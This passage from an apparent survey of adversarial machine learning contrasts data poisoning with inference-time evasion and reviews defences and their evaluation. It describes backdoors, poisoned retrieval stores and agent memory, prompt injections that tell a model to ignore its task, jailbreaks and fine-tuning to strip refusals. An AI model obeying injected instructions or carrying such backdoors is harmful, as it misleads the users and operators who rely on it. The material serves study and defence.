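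Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage, and evasion and privacy attacks in the deployment stage. This division mostly coincides with the one between causative and exploratory attacks, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) treats the two as the same. It uses "causative" as another word for training-time attacks and classifies inference-time attacks as a kind of exploratory attack.

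These definitions can conflict, though. Suppose someone obtains a confidential training set to build a copy of the model. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) counts this as a training-phase attack, but the attack alters nothing, so it is exploratory by the 2006 definition. Or suppose someone edits the parameters of a model already in service. Vassilev and colleagues describe model poisoning as modifying the trained model, which covers this case, but their glossary defines poisoning as interference during the training stage.

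### Who moves first

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the difference as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker chooses two procedures, one for corrupting the training data and one for corrupting the inputs that the model receives later. The algorithm fits a model to the resulting training data, and the model labels the resulting inputs. In an exploratory attack, the attacker doesn't use the training procedure. In a causative attack, the attacker uses it to influence the model and can coordinate it with the procedure for corrupting later inputs.

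So the poisoner acts before training sets the parameters, and the evader acts once they are fixed. In the notation of the earlier sections, their problems look like this:

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of moves | The learner fits *ŵ*, then the attacker chooses δ | The attacker chooses *P*, then the learner fits *ŵ* |
| Attacker's problem | Maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; *ŵ*) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε | Maximise *A*(*T*, *ŵ*(*P*)), where *ŵ*(*P*) is the *w* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, *w*) |
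| Role of *ŵ* | A constant | A consequence of the attacker's choice |

An attacker at inference time can adapt to the trained model, whereas a poisoner must predict how the poisoned data will affect training. Poisoning, however, lets the attacker change the model itself.

The detector from the last section accepts any measurement within 1 of its mean of 0. To get a measurement of 2 accepted, an evader has to change it to 1. A poisoner who has raised the mean to 1 can send the 2 unchanged. The detector will then also accept a 2 from anyone else and reject an ordinary −0.5, which is 1.5 away from the new mean.

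### What each attack needs and leaves behind

| | Inference-time attack | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to put an input in front of the model | A way into the training data, the parameters or the training code |
| Who is affected | Mainly people who rely on the answer to that input | Potentially every user, including users of models built on this one |
| How long the effect lasts | One answer, repeatable while the weakness remains | Until someone replaces or repairs the parameters |
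| Evidence | The input, if the operator kept it | Poisoned examples, if the developer kept them, and altered parameters |
| Cost to the attacker | Queries and computation, with quick feedback | Often little to plant, but a training run for each rehearsal |
| Remedy | Filter inputs, limit queries or harden the model | Remove the poison, then retrain or repair the model |

Whether poisoning needs more access than an inference-time attack depends on the system. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or buy an expired domain that may supply training data, while a bank's fraud detector may accept inputs only from the bank's customers. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on language models, defines an inference-time attack as one that goes through the input interface and requires no access to the training pipeline or the weights. This definition suits people who test a service from outside.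 Read strictly, however, it excludes white-box attackers who use evasion, because they need the weights to compute an adversarial example, even though they never change them.

An adversarial photograph causes a model to make an error about that photograph. The harm may spread from there, as when a scanner lets a virus into an office network, but the model's answers to other users don't change. Energy-latency attacks are an exception because they make other users wait. Poisoning, by contrast, alters the parameters used to answer every user. Poisoned parameters can also reach other products, since many developers start from a model that someone else trained. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that persisted after such developers fine-tuned the model, and others that persisted through additional safety training.

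The duration of an evasion is harder to define than the table suggests. Each successful attack affects one answer, but the weakness it exploits can persist after the model is replaced, because the same adversarial example may also fool the new model.

An inference-time attack doesn't change the model's parameter file, so the file's hash still matches and the only trace is the input itself. Poisoning leaves traces in the training data and the parameters, but they are hard to interpret. A technique called poison forensics starts from an attack that someone has noticed on a deployed model and works back to the training examples responsible, but it is of little use if the developer no longer has those examples.

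Barreno and colleagues suggested a different way to detect each kind of attack. To detect causative attacks, the operator tests the trained model on a set of known intrusions and close variants, and suspects an attack if the model misses too many. To detect probing, the operator looks for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary. Neither method would detect the other kind of attack. The test set would also fail to reveal a backdoor unless it happened to contain the trigger.

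Inference-time attacks are easier than poisoning mostly because the attacker gets feedback. An evader can try thousands of inputs and keep the one that works. A poisoner who buys an expired domain to supply altered images has to wait for a developer to download them and train on them, and usually can't tell which model will result or whether it will have learned the intended behavior.

Blocking an adversarial image stops that attack but leaves the model's weakness in place. Deleting poison from the training set does not fix a model that has already learned from it, so the developer has to retrain the model or try to repair it by pruning parts of the network or fine-tuning it on clean data. Retraining takes less computation if the developer has a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters saved partway through training) from before the model trained on the poison.

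### Why a defence against one may not help against the other

Cleaning the training data does not prevent evasion. The networks in the early adversarial-example experiments had not been poisoned, but small changes to an input still made them misclassify it.

The reverse is less clear. Adversarial training alters each training image within a set limit and trains the network to still output the image's label. Whether this also removes a backdoor should depend on the size of the trigger.

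Suppose the trigger is a white patch and the budget is the usual 8 levels out of 255. On a dark part of a photograph, the patch changes pixels by up to 255 levels, about 32 times the budget, so adversarial training never generates it as an attack. Adversarial training also uses the training labels as given. Training on a patched frog labelled "truck" teaches the network to answer "truck" for that picture and every slight alteration of it, which would make the backdoor more dependable. Ilyas and colleagues argue that robust training makes a network give up faint patterns and use features that survive small changes. If so, the network would keep using a bold patch that always comes with the label "truck", which is another reason to expect a more dependable backdoor.

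Adversarial training should work better against a faint trigger. Suppose the trigger changes no pixel by more than 8 levels, and 50 of the 5,000 frog images in the training set contain it and are labeled "truck". If the network begins to learn the trigger, adding it becomes the most damaging change available for the other 4,950 frog images. Adversarial training will find that change and train the network to answer "frog" despite it. The network is then trained on nearly identical images with both labels, and the correctly labeled ones outnumber the poisoned ones by 99 to 1.

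This argument is based on how the two methods work, and real networks may not follow it exactly. But it is consistent with Wang and Luan, who rate "defensive training" as partially effective against both adversarial examples and data poisoning. They list data sanitization as a defense only against attacks on training data, and note that it is ineffective once a model is trained.

From the start, Barreno and colleagues expected the two kinds of attack to need different defenses, though they called their suggestions speculative. Against causative attacks they proposed regularization, which penalizes complicated models so that the fit depends less on individual examples, including honest ones. Against exploratory attacks they proposed hiding information, such as which features the model uses. A poisoner may not need that information, and regularization does not stop anyone from searching the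 finished model for mistakes.

Defences can also interfere with one another. Wang and Luan cite work in which adversarial training made model extraction more effective. They also describe poisoning that makes a model overfit, which makes membership inference easier, so an attacker with access to both training and inference may use poisoning to prepare a privacy attack. Finally, they describe a defender who uses poisoning against model theft by slightly altering the model's answers, so that anyone who trains a copy on them unknowingly gives it a backdoor.

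A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in an input, so an operator who missed the poison in training may still be able to recognise the trigger in use and block or neutralise it. BagFlip, a method with a mathematical guarantee, covers both stages by training on random subsets of the data and adding noise to the training and test examples.

### A sticker on a stop sign

An inference-time attack and a poisoning attack can cause the same mistake on the same photograph, such as a car's camera system reading a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. In an inference-time attack, the attacker computes the sticker against the finished model, as Eykholt and colleagues did. In a poisoning attack, the attacker slips photographs of stop signs with this sticker, labelled "speed limit", into the training set, so that the sticker later triggers the mistake.

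If a network misreads a road sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, the sticker could be a backdoor trigger planted by poisoning or an adversarial example. To help tell which, an investigator could train a new network from scratch on data checked for the sticker, then show it the sign. If the sticker was a trigger, the new network will not have learned to associate it with speed limits and should read the sign correctly. If the sticker was an adversarial example, it may still work, since the new network will probably have learned many of the same patterns as the old one. Fine-tuning the old network would be a poorer test because backdoors can survive it.

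The test is more informative if the sticker still works. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, an adversarial sticker fools the new network 30% of the time, and a former trigger does so by accident 2% of the time. If the sticker works, the probability that it was adversarial is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or 94%. If it fails, the probability that it was a trigger is only 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.70), or 58%, because most adversarial stickers would also fail.

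Finding mislabelled images with the sticker in the original training data would be much better evidence of poisoning than the sticker's appearance. An optimisation program is unlikely to produce a plain yellow square, but a poisoner can choose any pattern as a trigger, including one that looks computed. Testing the sticker on other signs is also inconclusive. A simple trigger usually works on any image and many adversarial patterns work on only one, but attackers have made exceptions to both.

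In a third possible history, a road crew puts inventory stickers on speed limit signs, and the honest training photographs show them. The network learns to associate the stickers with speed limit signs, and an attacker who notices this moves one to a stop sign. This is evasion, since nobody tampered with training. But the parameters could be identical to those of a network that someone had poisoned with the same photographs. This is the earlier problem of telling a backdoor from a natural feature. Whether a model is poisoned depends on its history, which its parameters may not reveal. Here, retraining on the honest data would bring the flaw back, so the developer would also need photographs of other signs with stickers.

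### Cases on the line

Classifying attacks by whether they occur during training or use is awkward when a system stores information while in use. Two other tests are whether the attack changes the model's parameters and whether its effect persists in something the system itself retains. A sticker that stays on a sign for years doesn't meet the persistence test if it changes nothing in the cars that pass it.

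The system's answer is a function *F*(*x*; *w*, *s*) of the current input *x*, the parameters *w*, and any stored material *s* that the system consults, such as documents or notes. Ordinary evasion changes *x*, poisoning changes *w*, and many of the disputed cases change *s*.

| Case | When the attacker acts | Do the parameters change? | Does the effect persist in the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | During use | No | No |
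| Ordinary data poisoning | Before or during training | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor | In training, and usually again during use | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned document store | During use | No | Yes |
| Poisoned agent memory | During use | No | Yes |
| Poisoned live traffic | During use | Yes, at the next update | Yes |
| User chats later used for training | During use | Yes, perhaps months later | Yes |
| Malicious use of a fine-tuning service | After release, through more training | Yes, in one copy | Yes, in that copy |

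Knowing whether an attack persists and whether it changed the model's parameters is more useful than knowing when it happened. If the effects persist after the malicious input is gone, the operator has something to clean up. The operator can delete a malicious document, but has to retrain or repair a network whose parameters have changed.

Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, and in the game described above, backdoors use both of the attacker's procedures. Planting the backdoor is poisoning by every definition, and the attacker then exploits it by presenting the trigger. The attacker does not always need to be present at inference, though. Hu and colleagues tied a backdoor to a company's name in a file path, so an ordinary employee could set it off by typing the path.

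An attacker can poison the document store used in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant ones to a language model along with the user's question. A false document added to the collection affects the answer to every later question that retrieves it. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" but classify it as indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants material that the model reads while serving someone else. It is an inference-time attack because it happens after training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It persists as poisoning does, but deleting the document is enough to remove it.

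The document also does not need to contain instructions. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a system that classifies network traffic by consulting records of past traffic. In one attack, they relabelled records of intrusions as "benign" and left the rest of each record unchanged, so the search still ranked these records highly when similar intrusions came in. In the other attack, they took a genuine record and added an instruction telling the model to ignore its task.

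The two attacks needed different defences. The main defence against relabelling was a check that compares each record's label with the class its content most resembles. Recovery, where 1 means the performance of the clean system, was 1.0 when 1% of the store was poisoned and 0.57 when 30% was. The check can't detect an instruction attached to a correctly labelled record, so the system also scanned the text for injected instructions. Injection changed the model's answer in 35–55% of cases when the model read a single record, but in only 0.6–2.4% when it read several. The underlying detector was weak, with an average F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.27, against 0.68 for a conventional classifier on the same test. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how these defences differ than of how well a good detector would withstand the attacks.

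Attacks on models that learn from examples in their input resemble poisoning even more closely. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two such models for tables, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The user supplies labelled rows with each new row, and the model predicts the new row's label without changing any parameters. The researchers supplied 2,000 rows of network traffic. In 10 of them, they set certain measurements to ten standard deviations above the mean and labelled the rows "benign". TabPFN-2.5 then classified malicious traffic with the same extreme values as benign 95.9% of the time, and TabICL did so 99.7% of the time.

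This is a backdoor with a trigger, in a model whose parameters never changed, and replacing the rows removes it at once. A check on the range of each measurement would easily catch a trigger that extreme. A much more restricted attacker, who could only choose which genuine rows to supply, caused no systematic loss of accuracy even when choosing 20% of them. Nassiri and colleagues call the doctoring of rows a "context-time" attack, to distinguish it from changes to the row being classified. Classifying attacks by the order of moves works well here. The 2,000 rows serve as a training set, so an attacker who doctors them moves before the model's decision rule is fixed, while one who alters the new row moves afterwards.

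**An agent's saved memory** works in a similar way. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, and many agents keep notes from one session to the next. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the memory after session *t* as

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ),

where τₜ is the record of everything that happened in the session and *U* is the procedure that decides what to store. The next session begins by retrieving something from *M*ₜ. If the attacker alters one tool result, such as the text of a web page, the alteration enters τₜ, may enter *M*ₜ, and can then influence later sessions in which the attacker does nothing. A training update has the same form, with parameters in place of notes.

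The attacker may need little access. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the attacker cannot query the agent, see its answers or reach the user's device, and can only publish material that the agent might read. This attack has an injection phase and a trigger phase, much like a backdoor. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store made-up facts about the user, which the assistants could retrieve after the original content was gone.

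A prompt injection that gets into an agent's memory persists, so it doesn't fit the classification in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which lists prompt injection as transient, and poisoning and backdoors as persistent. One defence is to check each note before the agent saves it, but *MemPoison* (2026) finds that such checks become much less effective when the attack goes beyond plainly corrupted notes, for example to notes that stay dormant until a certain context arises. The damage is usually narrower than with poisoned parameters, because a memory tends to belong to one user or project, and the user can erase it.

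### Models that go on learning

When a deployed model learns from live traffic, an input it processes today can become a training example tomorrow. Barreno and colleagues warned that continuous learning makes causative attacks easier and that gradual ones may be hard to detect. Attackers targeted Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal after release, and Vassilev and colleagues class all three incidents as poisoning. That classification is sensible, but it means that "training stage" has to refer to how the system uses an input, even after release.

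*WAPP* (2026) describes a web application firewall that was vulnerable to poisoning in one form field and to evasion in another. The firewall learns what normal entries look like in each field and blocks everything else. When it learned from unfiltered traffic, its policy for a username field was degraded with 0.2% malicious requests and broken with 0.5%, or about two and five malicious requests alongside 990 harmless ones. The experiment favoured the attacker by assuming that existing security rules had flagged none of the malicious requests. The policy for a free-text field admitted attacks without any poisoning, because almost anything can be a normal comment. In a separate test, filtering the traffic by signals such as how many sources sent a value, and over how long, raised the measured resilience to poisoning from 53% to 90%. This filtering would not help with the free-text field, where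 the harmless traffic is itself too varied.

Attackers can also use poisoning to prepare for evasion. Huang and colleagues describe boiling frog poisoning, in which an attacker adds slightly more junk traffic to a network each week, so that a detector retrained weekly learns to classify large surges as normal. The attacker can then flood the network undetected. Increases of 5% or 15% a week made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while smaller increases took longer but were harder to notice.

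A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its developer's rules. It is an inference-time attack, and its effect ends with the conversation unless the developer later trains on the transcript. The same words then become training data and may make the next model more likely to comply with similar prompts. Because one message can have both effects, it makes more sense to classify each effect than the message. Several stages of language model training deliberately draw on large numbers of people, which gives poisoners an opportunity to contribute. Intention also matters, since a user who wanted only the forbidden answer didn't set out to corrupt the next model. That contamination is closer to what *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* calls noise, where nobody has chosen the errors strategically, though the next model may still learn from it.

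Fine-tuning services let customers train a company's model further on their own examples. Vassilev and colleagues count this as control of the model, and call it fine-tuning circumvention when a customer uses it to remove the model's refusals. This looks like poisoning because it happens during training and changes the model's parameters. However, the customer changes a private copy, and no other user receives the altered parameters. The purpose is the same as a jailbreak's, but the result lasts longer. If someone else plants examples in an honest customer's data, that is ordinary poisoning. Telling the two apart therefore also requires asking whose model the attacker has changed.

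One attack on these services fits neither category well. Researchers used a fine-tuning interface to make a model reveal personal information from its original training data. The attack changes the parameters of a copy of the model, but only to learn about the original. Its purpose makes it a privacy attack, like others that use only queries.

### Where the taxonomies disagree

Some recent taxonomies add a third stage, but the stage differs between them. Wang and Luan distinguish training-time, inference-time and deployment-time attacks, the last of which target "system updates, configurations, and integration points". But they list jailbreaks, model extraction, model inversion, membership inference and training-data extraction under both inference and deployment. In the NIST taxonomy, inference happens during the deployment stage. Using both labels adds little when an attack works by sending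 queries to a model and reading the answers.

Their main classification groups attacks by whether they flow from data to model, from model to data, and so on, regardless of timing. It puts jailbreaks in the same class as poisoning because both use data to make a model misbehave. This is useful for tracing how one attack leads to another, but it omits the difference in timing that determines whether a developer has to retrain.

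*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in brain–computer interfaces, adds a useful third category between training and inference for attacks on the systems that deploy and retrain models. These devices need routine model updates, and hijacking an update falls into this category.

The word "poisoning" causes some of the confusion. Apurba and colleagues attribute to NIST a definition of data poisoning that covers "training or inference data", but the 2025 glossary restricts it to training data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that the term alone is insufficient, because the poisoned object may be pretraining data, a document collection, a tool's description, an agent's memory or even a monitoring log. A simple remedy is to name the object, since the right response depends on it.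 An operator can erase poisoned memory, but erasing poisoned training data will not be enough.

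## Defences for deployed models and how they are tested

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences against adversarial images into three common types: training the classifier on adversarial examples, using a second model to reject suspicious images, and trying to remove the attacker's changes before classification. It also counts more than thirty published defences that later research showed to be ineffective. The first type, known as adversarial training, has held up best, but it only partly works.

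### Adversarial training

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* writes the goal as a min-max problem:

choose *w* to minimise the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ the maximum of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; *w*) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximisation finds the change to each image, within the attacker's budget, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, the program runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. It computes new attacks for the next batch because the network has changed.

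For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst change to the input lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights. With ε = 0.1, the score drops by 0.1 if the classifier uses one input with a weight of 1, but by 1 if it uses 100 inputs with weights of 0.1. Adversarial training therefore pushes a linear model to rely on a few strong signals rather than many faint ones.

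If the true inner maximum of the loss were small enough for an image, no change within the budget could make the network misclassify it. PGD only approximates that maximum, so adversarial training gives no such guarantee. Experiments suggest that PGD comes close. When the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly and none was much higher than the rest. Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

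Common versions of adversarial training use ten PGD steps per image, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and the parameter update needs one more, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Training for too long can also reduce robustness. In one run on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the test images jumped when the learning rate was reduced after 100 passes through the training data, then fell as training continued.

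A model's robustness depends on the norm used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several norms and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. A network trained against small changes to every pixel may not withstand large changes to a few pixels.

Finally, the network becomes less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with undefended ones of the same design. The robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 (with a budget of 8/255) and 8.5 points less on ImageNet.

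### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

A defence can also come with a proof of robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to turn any classifier into one that decides by vote. The new classifier adds different random noise to each of many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on every copy, and returns the most common label. The noise added to each colour value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

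Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The vote's winner then stays the same for every change to the image with ‖δ‖₂ below

*R* = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. Suppose σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

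The formula works because changing the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so only a limited share of the votes can change. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With two classes, the winner's share cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves the winner at least 75% of the votes, and a change of length 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%. No formula that uses only *p*A and *p*B can guarantee a larger radius.

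A radius of 0.64 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each to change by about 3 levels out of 255. Shifting every value by 8 levels, the usual budget, gives a change of length 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the guarantee would cover that only if the winning label got more than 99.9% of the votes. Adding a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to a dark background is a change of length about 8.7, so the guarantee doesn't cover stickers, nor does it cover most crops or rotations. It also ensures only that the answer will stay the same, whether or not that answer is correct.

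The probabilities are estimates too, since nobody can run every possible noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image to certify a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying one that was too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The number of copies limits the radius even if the model gives them all the same label. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius that can be certified is about 0.75 with 100 copies and only about 1.9 with 100,000.

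Prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. When the vote is too close, the classifier abstains, which happened on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image to bring the vote close to a tie, so that the classifier often gives no answer even though the guarantee still holds.

More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. At a radius of 0.5, the best ImageNet classifier was correct and certified on 49% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

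Formal verification tries to prove robustness by analysing the network itself. Exact methods determine whether any change within the budget alters the answer, but as of 2019 none worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Conservative methods scale better because they are allowed to return no verdict. One kind calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take. For example, if *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, then *a* − *b* lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The true range may be much narrower if *a* and *b* always rise together. This overestimate grows over many layers until the method can't certify networks that are robust. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no such method was feasible on networks large enough for ImageNet.

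### Gradients that mislead the attack

Most defences have no proof of robustness, so researchers test them by attacking them, and a weak attack makes a defence look strong. PGD needs gradients that point towards higher loss. If a defence hides or breaks those gradients, PGD fails, even when adversarial examples are as close to the original inputs as before. The neural malware detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 interfered with gradients in this way by accident.

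*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens and an attack for each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest of 16 levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The attacker can keep the rounding step when computing the model's output but leave it out when computing gradients. Since rounding changes the image only slightly, the gradients at the rounded image are accurate enough to guide the search over many steps.

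**Stochastic gradients** arise when a defence randomly alters each image, for example by resizing it. The gradient for one random alteration may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many alterations, much as Eykholt and colleagues searched for a sticker that worked across many photographs.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence passes the image through a network repeatedly, for example to clean it. If each pass halves the gradient, 50 passes shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The attacker can avoid computing gradients through the loop by searching only among images that the cleaning leaves unchanged.

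Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on misleading gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the attack limits the original papers had set. Without adversarial training, the six defences' accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One of them, the PGD version, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its original claims held.

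The paper also lists signs that a defence has probably disabled the attack without removing the weakness: a one-step attack beats PGD, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or raising the perturbation budget does not raise the success rate. Another sign is a success rate below 100% when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the image altogether. *Auto-ART* automates a test for this problem, and it flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to have it.

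### Adaptive evaluation

Researchers concluded that they should test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Suppose a second model, the detector, rejects images that look adversarial. Ordinary PGD fools the classifier but doesn't account for the detector, which may catch nearly every adversarial image. An adaptive attacker adds the detector's score to the loss and searches for an image that fools both models. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods.

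Defences have kept failing even though researchers know the rule. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more, and several recent defences had already come with adaptive tests. Part of the difficulty is that, as Athalye and colleagues note, an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none can. A failed attack may mean that the defence is good or that the attack was poor. The people who invented the defence usually choose the attack, and they have little reason to spend months trying to break their own work.

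No one can write a single adaptive test for all defences, since each test depends on the defence. The same problem affects language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although most were originally reported to have rates near zero.

Testing defences would take much less human effort if programs could design adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well language models can do this. Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers, found 211 suitable defences with public code, and got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must produce altered images. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy drops below half its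 original level.

Their agent works in four steps. It gets the defended model running, makes it possible to compute slopes, tries a one-step attack, and extends that to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step on 31 of the 51 real defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. So it failed mostly at getting old research code to run and making it differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions it didn't contain. Running the agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

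The published version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher scores.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The *AutoAdvExBench* scores are from July 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attack algorithms against language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. The *AutoAdvExBench* scores also aren't conclusive about any particular defence, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes had to use simplified versions of defences or imperfect settings.

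### The leaderboards

RobustBench is a public leaderboard meant to separate real progress from overestimates in a field with more than 3,000 papers. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. Its organisers argue that a fixed test is usually accurate if they restrict the kinds of model that can enter. They also accept results from adaptive attacks. Bunzel gives the model with the highest robust accuracy on each list.

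| List and budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four models use the MeanSparse method, and the newest entries date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a model by Bartoldson first on the main CIFAR-10 list. Both models use the WideResNet-94-16 network design.

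On that list, robust accuracy has risen from 46% in 2017 to 75%, but an attacker who can choose the photograph would still need to try only about four on average to find one that the leading model gets wrong. The pictures are also tiny, and the budget is known in advance. Results drop sharply on CIFAR-100, a harder task with the same kind of pictures in 100 classes.

The last column overstates how much accuracy a model loses by being made robust, because the best undefended models often have better designs. Bunzel's comparisons with undefended models of the same design are fairer, but about half of them use the accuracy of a similar design as a stand-in. At least one of these stand-ins seems to be wrong. The figure implied for the leading CIFAR-100 model is 95.34%, which is the accuracy Bunzel gives for that design on CIFAR-10. The average gap on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points when only exact matches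 are used, and 17.5 when the stand-ins are included.

### Larger models and more computation

Larger networks and more training data have improved robustness, but they may not be a practical way to reach human levels. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) examined how robustness grows with scale and how the results match human perception. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which Bartoldson co-wrote, cites that study as suggesting that scaling up existing adversarial training is highly inefficient and that the field needs a new approach.

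People may also score below 100%, since some permitted changes could alter what they see. Attacks on robust models tend to produce changes that make sense to people. McDonald and colleagues used a large budget of 64/255 to make a robust model call a football a cube by making the ball look cube-shaped. It isn't obvious that the model should still have answered "round".

Another proposal is to use more computation on each answer. In 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that letting a language model reason for longer reduced the success rate of several text attacks towards zero. It helped much less with images: adversarial images built against other models fooled OpenAI's o1-v 46% of the time, and still 39% with the most reasoning they tried.

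To explain this, McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation helps a model follow an instruction to resist an attack only if the model can make sense of the attacked image. They therefore expect the largest gains in models whose training included similar attacks. They tested three related models that answer questions about pictures. In one experiment, they used PGD to try to force a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. As a defence, they supplied a line of text, repeated up to five times, and used the prompt to tell the model to trust it over the picture. In another, the models classified 200 adversarial photographs, either directly or after reasoning in words.

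| Model | Adversarial training | PGD steps needed: no defence → five repetitions | Accuracy on attacked photographs: direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 → 7.4 | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 → 9.2 | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 → 63.2 | 62.0% → 73.0% |

The first experiment fits the hypothesis well, but it is artificial as a defence because, in the published example, the trusted text describes the ball as round, so the prompt contains the right answer. Also, an attacker who can run 25 PGD steps can usually run 63. The second experiment is more realistic, but its differences are smaller. Reasoning helped the undefended model by 6.5 points, which was not significant under McDonald and colleagues' strict threshold, and helped the other two by 9.5 and 11 points. With only 200 photographs, this is modest evidence of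 a difference between the models.

Two much larger undefended models gained 0.5 and 5 points, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. In a further test, thousands of words of reasoning made a model built for long reasoning significantly more robust only after the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images. Extra computation therefore seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it. McDonald and colleagues also cite work finding that longer reasoning can create new risks when attackers can read it or when the model acts on its own.

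### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

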